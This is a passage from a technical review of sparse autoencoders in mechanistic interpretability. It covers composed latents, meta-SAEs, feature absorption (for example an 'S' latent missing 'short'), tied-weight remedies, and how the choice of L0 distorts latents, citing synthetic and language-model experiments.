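where $x_{\text{blue}}$ and $x_{\text{square}}$ are the strengths of the two true features. A blue square gives $\sqrt{2}(1 + 1 - 1) = \sqrt{2}$, exactly the strength needed. A blue circle gives $\sqrt{2}(1 + 0 - 1) = 0$.

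This bias works only if the strengths stay close to 1. A blue circle with a "blue" strength of 1.5 would give 0.71, and the latent would fire incorrectly. Negative weights on the other colours and shapes help, because a blue circle then gives zero at any strength, provided its colour and shape are equally strong.

### Common pairs and rare features

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, made the argument for language models and also worried that latents used for combinations may leave none for rare features. Till's example has three true features and three latents. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together, while feature 3 is rare. The autoencoder may use one latent for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone and one for the pair, with none left for feature 3.

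How rare must feature 3 be? Let the pair occur with frequency $p_{12}$ and feature 3 with frequency $p_3$, all at strength 1. The combined latent saves $(2 - \sqrt{2})\lambda$ each time the pair occurs. Leaving out feature 3 adds an error of 1 each time it occurs but saves its penalty of $\lambda$. Dropping it therefore lowers the loss if

$$0.59\,\lambda\,p_{12} > (1 - \lambda)\,p_3.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, this happens when the pair is more than about 15 times as common as feature 3. A fourth latent might not solve this. If features 1 and 2 occur together in varying proportions, the extra latent may represent another mixture of the two, much as many latents can represent a common circle.

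Till thought that combinations explained why the dictionaries of Bricken and colleagues have many latents for "the", and why these latents become more specific as the dictionary grows. If the model has a separate feature for each topic, a small dictionary might combine "the" with mathematical prose in one latent. A larger dictionary might have one latent that adds topology to this combination and another that adds abstract algebra, without getting any closer to the true features.

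### Toy models with known features

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested the argument on a network whose true features they had chosen. There were four features, $x_1$, $x_2$, $y_1$ and $y_2$. Each input contained exactly one $x$ and one $y$, with strengths between 0 and 1, and all four pairs were equally likely. The network had to compress the input into two hidden units and reconstruct it. It learned to place $x_1$ and $x_2$ at opposite ends of one axis, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ at opposite ends of a perpendicular axis.

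They then trained sparse autoencoders on the two hidden units, with learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.003, values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 1, and five runs at each setting. In one dataset, the $x$ and the $y$ always had equal strength. At a typical setting, all five runs learned pairs, and only one found any true feature. In another dataset, the strengths were independent, and the autoencoders still learned pairs at almost every setting.

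A reader objected that in the equal-strength dataset the pairs are the true features. The activations lie only on the two diagonals between the axes, so they give no evidence that the axes are the features. Anders agreed that the autoencoder was not really learning composed features on this dataset.

The dataset with independent strengths is better evidence, because its activations fill a whole square. A filled square has the same variance in every direction, so the diagonals are not its principal directions, as the reader argued they were. The penalty distinguishes the diagonals from the axes. For latents along the axes, the total strength averages 1. For latents along the diagonals, the total is $\sqrt{2}$ times the larger of the two strengths, and this product averages 0.94. The diagonals therefore have a slightly lower penalty with equal reconstruction.

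Anders and colleagues also tried inputs that contained only one feature 75% of the time. More runs found true features, but many still learned pairs. By the same calculation, the average total is now 0.63 along the axes and 0.77 along the diagonals. The true features therefore have the lower loss, so the penalty does not explain why runs still learned pairs. Till suggested in the comments that such tiny autoencoders may get stuck in poor solutions, which seems the most likely explanation.

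The experiment is also unusual because two sets of two features give four features and four pairs, so a dictionary of pairs needs no extra latents. With $n$ features in each set, there would be $2n$ features but $n^2$ pairs, and each pair would be rarer. Anders and colleagues expected autoencoders to recover the true features when $n$ is large, except perhaps when two features nearly always occur together.

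### Combinations that the model itself stores

A combined latent may also be correct. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) points out that adding features together doesn't record how they relate. The sum of "duck" and "capybara" is the same whether the duck is sitting on the capybara or the capybara on the duck, so a model that distinguishes the two cases must store more than the sum.

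A model could store $x + Ay$, where $x$ and $y$ describe the two animals and $A$ is a fixed matrix. Each feature $v$ then has a second direction, $Av$, for the other position. If $v$ means "duck", so does $Av$, but a good dictionary would still have a latent for each. Alternatively, the model could multiply each entry of $x$ by each entry of $y$ and compress the resulting table to fit the activation space. This gives every ordered pair of features its own direction, so 1,000 features produce a million directions.

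In a model of the second kind, a latent for "preposition in writing about poetry" would match something the model stores. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that Bricken and colleagues found such a latent, and another for prepositions in scientific contexts, but no general preposition latent. They present their account as conjecture and report mixed results from studies that looked for such multiplication in real networks. For the additive kind, they suggest testing whether a single matrix turns many latents into their apparent duplicates, which would be strong evidence that the duplicates come from the model.

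### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether a large enough dictionary would contain the basic units of a model. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

They tested completeness with stitching, a method Bussmann and Leask introduced in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*. Stitching copies a latent from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error again. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the smaller dictionary already represented the latent's information, and the stitched dictionary now counts it twice.

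They trained eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 small. The error fell from 2.72 to 1.14 as the dictionaries grew, while L0 stayed between 35 and 44. They also compared two public dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so they sorted latents by decoder direction. They called a latent "novel" if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below a threshold, and a "reconstruction latent" otherwise. They set the threshold at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma, because adding latents below those values tended to reduce the error, while adding latents above them tended to increase it.

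Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. Adding all of them to the smallest dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. One novel latent fired on the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the smallest dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, error was 0.59 higher than at other times for the smallest dictionary and 0.29 higher for the larger one. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7, so random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain most of the novel latents.

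The threshold separates novelty from composition imperfectly. A latent that combines two perpendicular latents equally, such as "blue square", has a similarity of 0.71 to each, just enough to count as a reconstruction latent. A combination of three has a similarity of 0.58 to each and would count as novel, even if the smaller dictionary already had all its parts. Some of the 657 may be such combinations. But if most were, adding them would have counted the same information twice and raised the error, so many must contain something new.

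Leask and colleagues swapped reconstruction latents in whole groups, replacing related latents in the smaller dictionary with their counterparts from the larger one. This almost always lowered L0, as one would expect if the larger dictionary describes the same information with fewer active latents. The paper's main text reports that the error improved on average, but its appendix reports that the error generally increased. Some latents in the larger dictionary each resembled several in the smaller one, which composition explains but simple splitting does not.

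### Taking "Einstein" apart

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a second sparse autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The first was one of the GPT-2 dictionaries, with 49,152 directions. The meta-SAE had 2,304 units, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to rebuild each direction.

Many of the results make sense. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

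Leask and colleagues then gave the language model GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the latent's own description from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of size 3,072. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with its closest match from a small dictionary and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE became only slightly less accurate.

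The parts explain 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions, much more than one would expect if the directions had no shared structure. In GPT-2's 768-dimensional space, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of another random direction. Training the directions would raise that figure, but it would probably stay far below 55%.

The remaining 45%, which the meta-SAE leaves out, could be important. Apart from the initial, the parts listed for Einstein would also fit Max Planck, so whatever makes the latent specific to Einstein may be in that 45%, and it could be a true feature of its own.

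A meta-SAE has the same biases as any other sparse autoencoder. The researchers chose its size and the number of active meta-latents. With 49,152 meta-latents, it could copy every latent's direction and would find no parts. The meta-latents may also be combinations, and "German scientist" could have been a single part with different settings. The experiment is good evidence that many latents share components, but much weaker evidence that these components are the model's basic units, because a model that stored combinations as units could also have overlapping directions.

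Leask and colleagues doubt that any single dictionary size will produce canonical units, and they do not claim to have found any. They recommend choosing the size to suit the task. When they tested single latents as classifiers on eight datasets, the effect of dictionary size varied by dataset.

### Penalties against combined latents

As a remedy, Till proposed an extra penalty on decoder directions that are not perpendicular. This would penalize combined latents such as "blue square" and "blue circle", which have a cosine similarity of 0.5 in the nine-latent dictionary, but not "blue" and "square", which have a similarity of 0. A reader tried such a penalty on a one-layer language model, and the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828 at about the same sparsity.

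The penalty did not help in the toy model of Anders and colleagues. The four pairs in that model are the four true features rotated by 45 degrees, with the same angles between them, so the penalty does not favor either set. In some runs it made the result worse, because two latents settled on the same direction. The absolute similarities of one such latent to the other three summed to 1, and to reach a more useful direction it would have had to pass through a position where they summed to 2.12.

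*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds a similar penalty to a TopK autoencoder, aiming to let one feature be changed without disturbing others. *MetaSAEs* (2026) instead trains a meta-SAE alongside the main autoencoder and penalises latents that the meta-SAE can rebuild from a few parts. This second penalty is closer to the definition of composition, because two latents can have similar directions without either being a combination.

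*C$^{2}$R* (2026) measures composition as each latent's highest cosine similarity to another latent, averaged over the dictionary, and reports lower values than competing methods, including on an 8-billion-parameter model. This measure would detect the nine colour-and-shape latents, but it would give the true features and the rotated pairs in the toy model the same score. A low value therefore shows that latents overlap less, which is useful in itself, but it doesn't show that they match true features.

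### What later layers use

All the methods so far use activations or decoder directions learned from them. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that this information may not be enough. In its example, which also uses colours and shapes, a sparse autoencoder will learn the combinations, but if later layers use colour and shape independently, the model's features are colour and shape. Adjusting the sparsity penalty probably would not help, and a method designed to prefer separate attributes would assume the answer in advance.

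The essay recommends using information from several layers or, as Bushnaq and colleagues later did, from the weights. A more direct approach is to remove parts of an activation and observe the output. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) introduces a framework that does this by keeping or removing different subsets of latents on each prompt, with the rest of the activation unchanged, and checking whether their separate effects predict their joint effect.

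Suppose the model uses "blue" and "square" independently. If removing "blue" lowers the score of some next word by 2 and removing "square" lowers it by 3, removing both should lower it by 5. If the score instead depends only on the combination, removing either one might lower it by 3, and removing both would also lower it by 3, because removing one already eliminates the combination.

A result of the second kind would show that the combination matters to the model, but not that this layer stores it as a unit. A later layer could detect blue squares from separate colour and shape features, just as the encoder with a bias did. One could check for a stored unit by comparing average activations $\bar{a}$ for four kinds of object:

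$$\bar{a}_{\text{blue square}} - \bar{a}_{\text{blue circle}} - \bar{a}_{\text{red square}} + \bar{a}_{\text{red circle}}.$$

If the layer only adds colour and shape, the terms cancel to zero. If it has an extra direction for one of the combinations, that direction remains. Removing it from the activations would show whether later layers use it.

The better dictionary could differ between parts of the same model. One part might use the whole Einstein combination to recall a date of birth, which would suit a dictionary with a single Einstein latent. Another might use only the "German" component to predict a German word, which would suit a dictionary of separate attributes.

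## Absorption: a general latent fails to fire on specific cases

Some concepts imply others. Every labrador is a dog, and the word "short" starts with S. In such cases, a sparse autoencoder can learn a latent for the general concept that fails to fire on some specific cases. For example, a latent may fire on most words that start with S but not on "short", because the latent for "short" already adds the S direction. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this absorption in *A is for Absorption* and found it in every one of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders they tested.

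### The missing S in "short"

First letters suit this kind of test because the right answer is always known. A language model receives "short" as a single token, not as five letters, so it has to learn each token's spelling during training. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the activations at the new word.

For each letter, the researchers trained a linear probe, a classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations to predict whether a word starts with that letter. The probe's weights form a direction in activation space, so they could compare it with the directions of the latents.

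In a Gemma Scope autoencoder for layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, one latent looked like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score was 0.81 out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines precision (the share of firings that are correct) with recall (the share of S words on which the latent fires). The latent did not fire on "short", although the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. A different latent, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", fired instead.

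The "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the similarity for the S latent. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly as the S latent does on other words, so the two latents added similar amounts of the S direction.

To find out whether the model used this, Chanin and colleagues set latents to zero one at a time and measured how far the model's score for "S" fell relative to the average score for the other letters. Zeroing the "short" latent lowered this relative score by more than 6, and zeroing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. When they removed the S direction from the "short" latent and repeated the test, the large effect disappeared.

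This second step is strong evidence because a cosine similarity of 0.12 means the S direction accounts for only $0.12^2$, or 1.4%, of the latent's squared length. Almost everything else about "short" was still there, so the effect must have come from the small S component.

### Why the penalty favours an exception

Here "starts with S" is the parent feature and "short" is the child feature, which never occurs without the parent. We assume that their directions $d_p$ and $d_c$ are perpendicular unit vectors and that each feature has strength 1 whenever it is present. The activation vector is then $d_p$ for most S words and $d_p + d_c$ for "short".

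An autoencoder with one latent for each true feature reconstructs both vectors exactly. So does one with absorption, which has these two latents:

| Latent | Encoder reads | Decoder adds |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | $d_p - d_c$ | $d_p$ |
| Child | $\sqrt{2}\,d_c$ | $(d_p + d_c)/\sqrt{2}$ |

On an ordinary S word, the parent latent has strength 1 and the child latent 0. On "short", the parent latent's input is $1 - 1 = 0$, so it stays off. The child latent has strength $\sqrt{2}$ and adds $d_p + d_c$, the whole vector.

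Suppose that the parent occurs in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%, so the parent occurs alone in 20%. The average total strength and L0 are:

| | Total strength | L0 |
|---|---|---|
| True features | $0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 2 = 0.30$ | 0.30 |
| Absorption | $0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 1.41 = 0.27$ | 0.25 |

Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, so even a very weak sparsity penalty favours absorption in this example. Absorption reduces the penalty on each "short" by as much as a combined latent reduces it on each "blue square". Unlike a combined latent for two independent concepts, absorption doesn't require adding a latent to the dictionary, so it can occur even when there are exactly as many latents as true features.

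In their appendix, Chanin and colleagues prove a version with a dial, $\delta$, that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The parent's encoder reads $d_p - \delta d_c$ and the child's decoder adds $d_c + \delta d_p$. Reconstruction is perfect at every setting, and the average total strength is

$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10},$$

where $p_{11}$ is the probability that both features occur and $p_{10}$ the probability that the parent occurs alone. With the rates above, this falls from 0.30 to 0.25, not to 0.27. The difference arises because the child's decoder direction in the proof has length $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, not the usual 1, which allows a smaller latent value.

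With the length fixed, the total strength when both features occur is $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. This still falls continually from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1, so the proof's conclusion holds, and training can move towards absorption in small steps. L0, by contrast, stays at 0.30 until $\delta$ reaches 1, because the parent latent still fires weakly on the child before then.

The proof compares only dictionaries of this one form. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports that Lionel Levine goes further in a research agenda, proving that the best possible dictionary for two such features has one latent for the parent and one for the sum of parent and child. This is consistent with Dorrell's theorem because the S latent doesn't fire on "short", so the two latents are not nested.

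### Four features with known directions

Chanin and colleagues tested the argument on synthetic data with four true features at right angles to each other in a 50-dimensional space. One feature occurred in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each, always with strength 1. They trained an autoencoder with four latents on 100 million of these inputs.

When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then made one of the rare features occur only with the common one, still in 5% of inputs. The common feature's latent no longer fired when that rare feature was present, and the rare feature's latent added both features' directions to the reconstruction. The two features that remained independent kept their correct latents.

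The comparison isolates the cause well because the directions, rates and training settings were the same. Absorption would not have worked on the independent data, where the common feature accompanies the rare one only a quarter of the time. A decoder that always added both would be wrong the other three quarters of the time.

Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK autoencoder, which has no penalty on how strongly latents fire. The test used 12 features. The parent occurred in 40% of inputs, the child in 60% of those, and each of the other ten in 15% of all inputs. Inputs contained 2.14 features on average, but the autoencoder could use only 2 latents per input. With absorption, an average of 1.90 latents is enough. The limit was therefore slightly too low to represent every feature with its own latent, and the experiment does not show whether a higher limit would have prevented absorption.

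Plascencia tried a much more crowded case, with 256 true features in 64 dimensions and an average of up to eight present at once. In some of the datasets, every feature belonged to a parent-child pair. In the 200 main training runs and another 3,300 that used a more common training procedure, no autoencoder recovered all the features, and no latent met the criterion for a merged parent and child. Reconstruction was almost perfect in the main runs, but the typical feature's closest latent had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7, and the latents fired 10 to 28 times as often as the true features.

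The calculation above shows what the loss rewards, but training may not reach that solution. Clean absorption requires latents that already roughly match true features, and few did in Plascencia's data. That result does not count against the "short" example, where the latents were recognisable and the researchers checked their effects on the model.

### Partial absorption

In a real model, features vary in strength. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary around 1 in the four-feature test, the parent latent no longer switched off completely:

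| Parent strength | Child strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

They call this partial absorption. The numbers follow from the geometry. To supply a child strength of 1 with a latent value of 1.27, the child latent's direction must have a child component of $1/1.27 = 0.79$. The direction has length one, so its parent component is 0.62, and the child latent also adds $1.27 \times 0.62 = 0.78$ of the parent. The parent latent supplies the rest, 0.22 or 0.12. When the parent's strength is only 0.75, the child latent adds slightly too much. The parent latent cannot go below zero to correct this, so it stays off.

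A monitor that counts the parent latent as active only above 0.5 would miss the parent in all three rows where the child is present.

Absorption can also happen when the child sometimes occurs without the parent. In another test, the child occurred with the parent in 95% of cases and alone in 5%. When both were present, the parent latent had a value of 0.67 instead of 1, and the child latent supplied the other third. This causes a reconstruction error when the child occurs alone, because the child latent still adds some of the parent direction. A stronger sparsity penalty should produce more of this kind of absorption, since the penalty has to outweigh that error.

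### Counting splits and absorbed words

To measure absorption in real models, Chanin and colleagues first had to distinguish it from ordinary feature splitting. In one case of splitting, a Gemma Scope autoencoder for layer 0 has one latent for a lower-case "l" at the start of a token and another for a capital "L", and the two are easy to regroup.

They detect such splits with k-sparse probing, which trains a classifier on only $k$ latents. These are the $k$ latents with the largest weights in an initial probe trained with a sparsity penalty. If going from $k$ to $k+1$ latents raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count the extra latent as part of a split. For "L", the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08 and each later one by less than 0.01. For "N", F1 hardly changed after the first latent. The results are similar for any threshold from 0.01 to 0.05. An absorbing latent such as the one for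 "short" rarely raises F1 enough to be counted, because it adds only one of the thousands of words that start with its letter.

They then look for words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the letter's latents fires. For each of these words, they estimate how much every active latent contributes to the model's choice of letter, using integrated gradients as a faster substitute for removing the latents one by one. They count a word as absorbed if the most important latent passes two tests:

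- its cosine similarity with the probe is above 0.025;
- its effect exceeds that of the next latent by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe correctly assigns to the letter. Suppose the probe correctly classifies 1,000 S words and the S latents miss 100 of them. If 60 of those 100 meet both conditions, the absorption rate is 60 out of 1,000, or 6%.

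The cosine threshold is a weak filter, since about 12% of random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional space at each layer would exceed 0.025. Chanin and colleagues use it only to avoid running the slower test on latents clearly unrelated to the letter. The evidence comes from the slower test, which measures the effect on the model's output. They consider any threshold from 0.5 to 3.0 reasonable for that effect.

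The absorption rate probably understates the problem. It counts only cases where the letter's latents are completely off, so it misses partial absorption, and it also misses words where several latents share the parent direction. The metric stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will write its answer, and changing the activations at the original word has little effect. The paper suggests measuring each latent's share of the probe direction instead, which would work at every layer but would not show that the model uses the latent.

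In the Gemma Scope autoencoders, splitting and absorption were both more common at low L0. Absorption was also more common in wider dictionaries, with no clear pattern across layers. The effect of width agrees with the calculation, since a wider dictionary has room for more single-word latents, each of which can absorb the letter's direction.

Changing L0 does not easily fix the problem. At low L0, the letter latents were precise but missed many words, while at high L0 they caught more words but also fired on many wrong ones. F1 was best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. The best L0 also varied by letter, and for rare letters such as "z" it was the lowest available. None of the autoencoders matched the linear probes.

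Chanin and colleagues also trained autoencoders on early layers of two other open models, Alibaba's Qwen2 0.5B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. They found absorption in both models, and for Llama they found it in both ReLU and TopK autoencoders. These results show that absorption is not peculiar to Gemma Scope, but the sample is too small to rank the designs.

### Errors that the strongest examples do not show

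People usually interpret a latent by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly. For the S latent, those texts all contain words that start with S. They do not reveal absorption, because they show only where the latent fired, and absorption stops it from firing on words such as "short". Testing the latent on a random sample of words would not help much either, because few of them would be words that it misses.

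The exceptions matter most when nobody has a list of correct answers. Chanin and colleagues could check the S latent against a dictionary, but users of a latent that seems to track deception cannot check it against every deceptive text. That latent might miss one kind of deception that has its own latent.

Absorption can also make interventions fail. Chanin and colleagues tried to change which letter Gemma-2-2B would name by setting the latent for the true letter to zero and turning on the latent for another letter. This worked best in layers 7 to 9, where it did well on average but changed the answer completely for some words and had no effect on others. Absorption would explain the failures, since zeroing the true letter's latent does nothing on a word where it was already off. The paper doesn't test whether those were the absorbed words.

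The absorbing latents are harder to find and add to the monitor than the three parts of the base64 latent were. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that a typical letter had 79 absorbing latents in one TopK autoencoder with about 65,000 latents, and that covering half of the absorbed tokens took 26 of them. Across autoencoders, many of these latents stood for a word together with its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "zuhause". Adding that latent to a monitor for words starting with H would catch "home" but would also falsely flag "zuhause".

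### What the linear probe assumes

Every absorption rate of this kind treats the probe as correct. That assumes the model uses a single "starts with S" direction for all such words, and that the autoencoder ought to find this human category. For "short", the removal test supports the first assumption, but the second is more doubtful.

Zhang and colleagues examined a latent for "starts with S" that missed 682 tokens in their test set. By their measure, 486 of these were absorbed, 306 of them by a single latent. But only 56% of the tokens on which that latent fired start with S. The others contain "st" somewhere else, as in "RestController", so the latent seems to represent the letter sequence "st", a category that overlaps with "starts with S" but neither includes it nor falls within it.

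Across 31 autoencoders, they found 7,067 absorbing latents, none of which fell inside its parent latent in their analysis. They conclude that absorption is an overlap between two different concepts, not a child inside a parent. Part of this result follows from the definition, because an absorbing latent fires where its parent does not. It is more informative that, in the autoencoders with the most absorption, about half of the tokens that absorbing latents fired on did not start with the letter. The simple calculation does not cover this case. If a latent that adds the S direction fires on "RestController", either the reconstruction is wrong there or another latent has to correct it.

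Not every miss is absorption. Zhang and colleagues examined 327 Indonesian verbs with two common prefixes that the probe classified correctly but the letter's latent missed. Only 7 were absorbed. The model itself represented the first letter of these verbs weakly, so the autoencoder was not at fault. Across all their autoencoders, absorption explained 19% of the tokens that the letter latents missed, although it explained 50–71% in some wide TopK autoencoders with low L0. Low recall alone is therefore a poor measure of absorption.

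### Measures beyond first letters

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the first-letter test to families of related concepts. It replaces the removal test with a measure of how much of the probe direction each latent supplies. A case counts as full absorption if the main latents are off and one other latent supplies at least 40% of that direction. A second score, for partial absorption, measures how much other latents contribute when the main ones fall short. Both scores still require labelled examples and a probe.

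Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, propose measures that need neither. Given a parent latent and a child latent, they compute

$$P(\text{parent fires} \mid \text{child fires}).$$

In the four-feature example, this measure is 1 for the true features and 0 under full absorption. To detect what they call soft absorption, they check whether the parent's strength rises or falls with that of its strongest active child. They applied these measures to autoencoders trained on visual data, including several designed to learn hierarchies, and found both forms of absorption common enough to damage the hierarchies.

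These measures need a list of parent-child pairs, which may come from the autoencoder's design or from a later analysis. A list based on which latents fire together would leave out the worst cases, because a fully absorbed parent never fires with its child.

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" differently, to mean that specific concepts such as "apple" and "pear" collapse into one shared "fruit" direction. Suppose that $k$ specific concepts are present, each consisting of the shared direction plus its own part of size $\alpha$. Using only the shared direction needs one latent and leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$, while representing each concept needs $k$ latents and leaves no error. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent, the shared direction gives a lower total loss when $\lambda$ exceeds $\alpha^2 k/(k-1)$. The autoencoder then loses the specific latents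 and keeps the general one intact, so a low absorption rate in one sense is not evidence of a low rate in the other.

### Tied weights and other remedies

Absorption requires the encoder and decoder to differ. The parent latent's encoder direction is $d_p - d_c$, but its decoder direction is $d_p$. Tied weights make the two directions the same. If both were $d_p - d_c$, the latent would wrongly subtract $d_c$ from the reconstruction of every ordinary S word. *Broken Latents*, a follow-up to *A is for Absorption*, reports that tied weights solved absorption in the four-feature test and also when the dictionary had more latents than there were true features.

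They failed when the dictionary was too small. In one test, 20 true features shared five latents. When the features were independent, the autoencoder represented the five that mattered most for reconstruction. The researchers then made a sixth feature, which had no latent of its own, occur whenever either of two represented features did. The latents for those two now each included part of the sixth feature and a negative part of the other's feature. The latents no longer matched true features, though this is not absorption in the strict sense because no latent has an exception.

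Nobody knows how many true features a language model has, and most dictionaries are probably too small to represent them all. When the researchers trained tied autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, they still saw absorption or something like it. In the synthetic data, the damaged latents had several separate peaks in their activation strengths, and an extra penalty on weak activations repaired the latents. The researchers have struggled to make this penalty work on a language model, perhaps because the peaks overlap.

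*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the autoencoder. Each child latent has an assigned parent and can fire only if the parent does. On GPT-2 small, the Tree SAE had less splitting and absorption than a TopK autoencoder, and about as little as Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size. However, many of the Tree SAE's latents never fired.

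The rule also doesn't guarantee a meaningful hierarchy. In one case, a latent for political words such as "Republican" always fired with a latent for times of day and days of the week, because the time latent was weakly active on the political words. Cao and colleagues therefore also require that the parent's direction help reconstruct the child concept. Some pairs in their trained trees still fail this requirement.

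Other methods keep the dictionary flat. *C²R* adds a penalty for inconsistency across samples to a BatchTopK autoencoder. It had the lowest absorption and splitting rates among the methods that reconstruct activations well, but the paper does not count Matryoshka autoencoders in that group.

Changing the penalty may not be enough, because training can also get stuck. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse a loss that includes only reconstruction error, with sparsity enforced by the activation function. They prove that hierarchical concepts create absorption patterns at which no small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone reduces the loss. Their remedy, feature anchoring, ties some of the learned directions to known ones, and it improved recovery on synthetic data and real activations. The probes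 could supply known directions for first letters, but there is no known direction to use as an anchor for a concept that nobody has thought to look for.

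## How sparsity level, dictionary size, architecture and random seed change the latents

Training a sparse autoencoder requires choosing a sparsity level, a dictionary size, a type of encoder and a random seed. None of these choices affects the language model, so any change they cause in a latent comes from the method. Comparing settings can't show which version of the latent is right, so researchers often repeat the comparison on synthetic data, where they know the true features.

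### Too few active latents

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value, the average number of true features present in an input. Below that value, latents start to mix features. Researchers usually treat L0 as a trade-off instead, with lower values giving simpler descriptions and higher values giving more accurate ones.

Take two perpendicular features, A and B, each of strength 1, and eight inputs. Three inputs contain only A, three contain only B, and two contain both, for an average of 1.25 features per input. Suppose the autoencoder has two latents but can use only one at a time, and that the second latent points along B. The squared errors then depend on the first latent:

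| Direction of the first latent | A alone | B alone | A and B | Total for eight inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A and B in the ratio 2 to 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |

The correct latents do worse because they leave out a whole feature whenever A and B occur together. Tilting the first latent towards B adds a small error when A occurs alone but halves the total error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version of this result for a TopK autoencoder with tied weights. If some inputs contain more features than the autoencoder can use, a small change to the correct dictionary will lower the error, so training moves away from the true features even if it starts with them.

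They also tested this on five synthetic features, each present in 40% of inputs, for a true L0 of 2. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five perfectly. Another started from the correct dictionary but was trained with an L0 of 1.8, and its latents for the other four features each picked up some of the first feature. When they made the correlations negative, those latents picked up a negative amount of it. With no correlation, the latents stayed correct.

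The proof doesn't predict that last result, since it only requires features to occur together. In the eight inputs above, A and B occur together less often than chance, and the first latent still gains some of B. The results probably differ because the proof leaves out the decoder's constant offset. An offset can supply the average amount of a missing feature, so a latent improves the reconstruction only by adding the difference from that average, and this difference depends on the correlation between the features.

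Negative mixing could affect many latents, because most concepts rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a French poetry latent that includes a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Boosting this latent to steer a model would also push the activations in a direction that may have no meaning in the model.

In a larger test, with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an L0 of 5 damaged every latent. An L0 of 18 also caused mixing but left many latents correct. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features under the same limit. Researchers often compare autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and on such a plot the correct dictionary would look worse.

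### Looking for the right L0

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a substitute that needs only the decoder. It is the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of the $h$ decoder directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)}\sum_{i<j} \lvert\cos(d_i, d_j)\rvert.$$

Latents overlap when the same feature is mixed into them. In the example with eight inputs, the measured overlap rises from 0 to 0.45. In the test with 50 features, it was lowest at the true L0.

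They then trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B at many values of L0. The overlap increased sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and classifiers built on a few latents performed best near the same L0. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they estimate that the correct L0 is 200 to 250. Most of the public dictionaries they looked up have an L0 below 100.

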